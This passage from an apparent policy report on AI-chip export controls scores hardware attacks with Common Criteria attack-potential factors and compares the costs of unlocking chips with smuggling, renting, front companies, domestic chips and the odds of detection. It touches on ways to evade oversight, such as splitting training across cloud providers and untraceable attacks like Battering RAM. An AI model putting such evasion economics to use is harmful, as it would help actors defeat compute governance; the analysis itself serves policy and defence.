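Smart-card evaluators compare attacks more systematically. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for security testing, a laboratory tries to break a card and gives each attack points for five main factors: the time it takes, the attacker's expertise, the knowledge of the design required, the number of sample cards, and the equipment. The laboratory scores finding the attack separately from repeating it, then adds the two scores.

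In one widely used version of the scale, an attack that scores 31 or more requires an attacker with "high" potential. A card can receive the strictest rating only if no known attack on it scores below 31. The table applies that version to the two routes compared above. The scores are rough estimates for attackers working from public information.

| Factor | Editing: find | Editing: repeat | Firmware exploit: find | Firmware exploit: repeat |
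|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Expertise | 7 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the design | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Samples | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 14 | 13 | 0 |

Editing scores 32, which would just meet the strictest standard. The firmware exploit scores 13, too low for even the weakest rating, although finding it might take an equally expert team just as long. Most of the difference comes from the second stage, because anyone can run the finished exploit in minutes.

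An accelerator would need a different scale from the one used for smart cards. The longest time category begins at about a month, so a two-year project gets the same score as a six-week one. The scale counts samples regardless of price, though thirty smart cards cost very little and thirty accelerators cost $900,000. It rates the difficulty of repeating an attack once, but the owner of 10,000 chips needs to know how many will survive and how long the job will take. An edited accelerator also has to run for years, whereas a smart-card attack may succeed as soon as it reveals a key.

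The evaluators would need the chip's design documents, special test samples and permission to destroy working chips. Nvidia would have to share those documents with a laboratory that every party to the scheme trusted. No such evaluation of an AI accelerator is known, and the H100's level 2 FIPS rating doesn't require one.

A simpler way to get some data would be a public prize for finding flaws in the hardware security of today's AI chips, which CNAS recommended. If a $10 million prize went unclaimed for several years, that would be some evidence that the research is expensive. It would be little evidence about states, which might prefer to keep a working attack secret.

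### Smuggling, renting and domestic chips

An owner would also compare unlocking with other ways of getting computing power. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* values 1,700 H100-class chips at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each, so the $30,000 used in these examples is about right for that generation. Reliable prices for the newest chips are harder to find because large buyers usually negotiate them in private.

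Smuggling is an alternative to unlocking only while chips without license checks are available. If every new chip needed a license, a smuggled one would arrive locked, and the buyer would have to pay for both smuggling and unlocking. For a while, smugglers could sell older chips instead. If we assume they charged 50% above the normal price, a $30,000 chip would cost an extra $15,000. Unlocking, at $50 million for research plus $4,000 per chip, would then be cheaper only for someone who needed more than about 4,500 chips.

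The supply of smuggled chips is very uncertain. CNAS (2023) simulated a concerted effort to smuggle AI chips into China, and its estimates ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year. The highest estimate was about 4% of expected world production in 2025. In September 2026, Georgetown University's CSET report *Tracking AI Chips* still called the smuggling indisputable but its exact volume unknown. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC.

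Front companies could also deceive a license authority. rebuilding.tech describes a US export exception, since withdrawn, that let companies in many countries each receive up to 1,700 advanced chips a year without an export license. Smugglers could set up a shell company online for a few thousand dollars. At $5,000, that is about $3 per chip for the full 1,700. If a front company could get chip licenses just as easily, smugglers would have no need to attack the hardware, because the licenses would be genuine.

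Renting is attractive for short projects. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, the $9,000 it costs to unlock a chip in the example would pay for 3,600 hours of rental, or about five months. If the attacker also had to buy the chip, the $39,000 total would cover 21 months. Renting would also save the attacker the cost of electricity.

The cloud company would need valid licenses for its chips and might have to check its customers. But Ansari notes that a customer refused by one company can divide the work among several. He cites a RAND calculation that training the language model BLOOM could in theory have been split into 58 parts of 10^22 operations each to avoid attention. He says cloud companies would find this hard to detect unless they shared information.

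A state could buy chips from its own manufacturers, with no foreign license check. The cost to compare is the domestic chip's price divided by its speed relative to the foreign chip. With invented prices, if a domestic chip cost $15,000 and ran at 40% of the speed of a $30,000 foreign chip, the same amount of computing would cost $37,500. That is slightly less than the $39,000 it would cost to buy the foreign chip and unlock it for $9,000. The domestic chips would probably use more electricity, however.

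Ansari cites one author who describes Chinese chip manufacturing as "generations behind" in key areas, and another who sees recent Chinese chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. He also cites a study that found overly strict export controls can speed up the development of a rival's own chip industry. A license requirement could have the same effect, leaving fewer foreign chips worth unlocking.

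The computing needed for a given result also tends to fall. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) presents a RAND model in which falling costs steadily increase the number of people and groups with a reason to acquire a dangerous AI capability. Cheaper training would make unlocking less attractive relative to renting, because the research cost of unlocking stays the same. If a project needed 1,000 chips instead of 10,000, unlocking them would still cost $54 million in the example, or $54,000 each.

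### The chance of getting caught

A penalty for cheating raises the expected cost by *q* · *L*, where *q* is the chance of detection and *L* is what the owner loses if detected. In the example, unlocking 10,000 chips gains the owner $210 million, their $300 million value minus the $90 million cost. If detection means losing all the chips and paying a $500 million fine, the attack becomes unprofitable once *q* exceeds about 26%.

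Inspectors could reach that level with fairly poor methods, since ten independent inspections with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance of detection.

A large research team also makes secrecy harder. If each of 50 employees has a 1% chance per year of reporting the project, the chance that at least one does within two years is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. For this reason, Petrie and Aarne expect companies to involve only a few trusted employees. But dozens of employees took part in Volkswagen's emissions fraud, so 1% may be too high for a company whose staff are loyal or afraid.

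Some attacks, such as Battering RAM, leave nothing for an inspector to find. KU Leuven warns that a server's maintenance staff could carry out Battering RAM, and SecurityWeek reports that the researchers think the attacker needs only brief access. Firmware exploits leave no physical mark either, and if the owner can also forge attestation, inspectors may have to rely on whistleblowers or on signs such as electricity use that doesn't match the licensed work.

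Location checks would help find smuggled chips. CNAS (2025) recommends software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* considers a software system feasible and relatively cheap. According to Ansari, it estimates the cost at under $1 million for several years, including a few dozen servers. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and recommends physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It also warns that location checks have significant shortcomings and would mainly help by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive.

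A state that has already broken an agreement openly has no detection to fear, only sanctions or retaliation.
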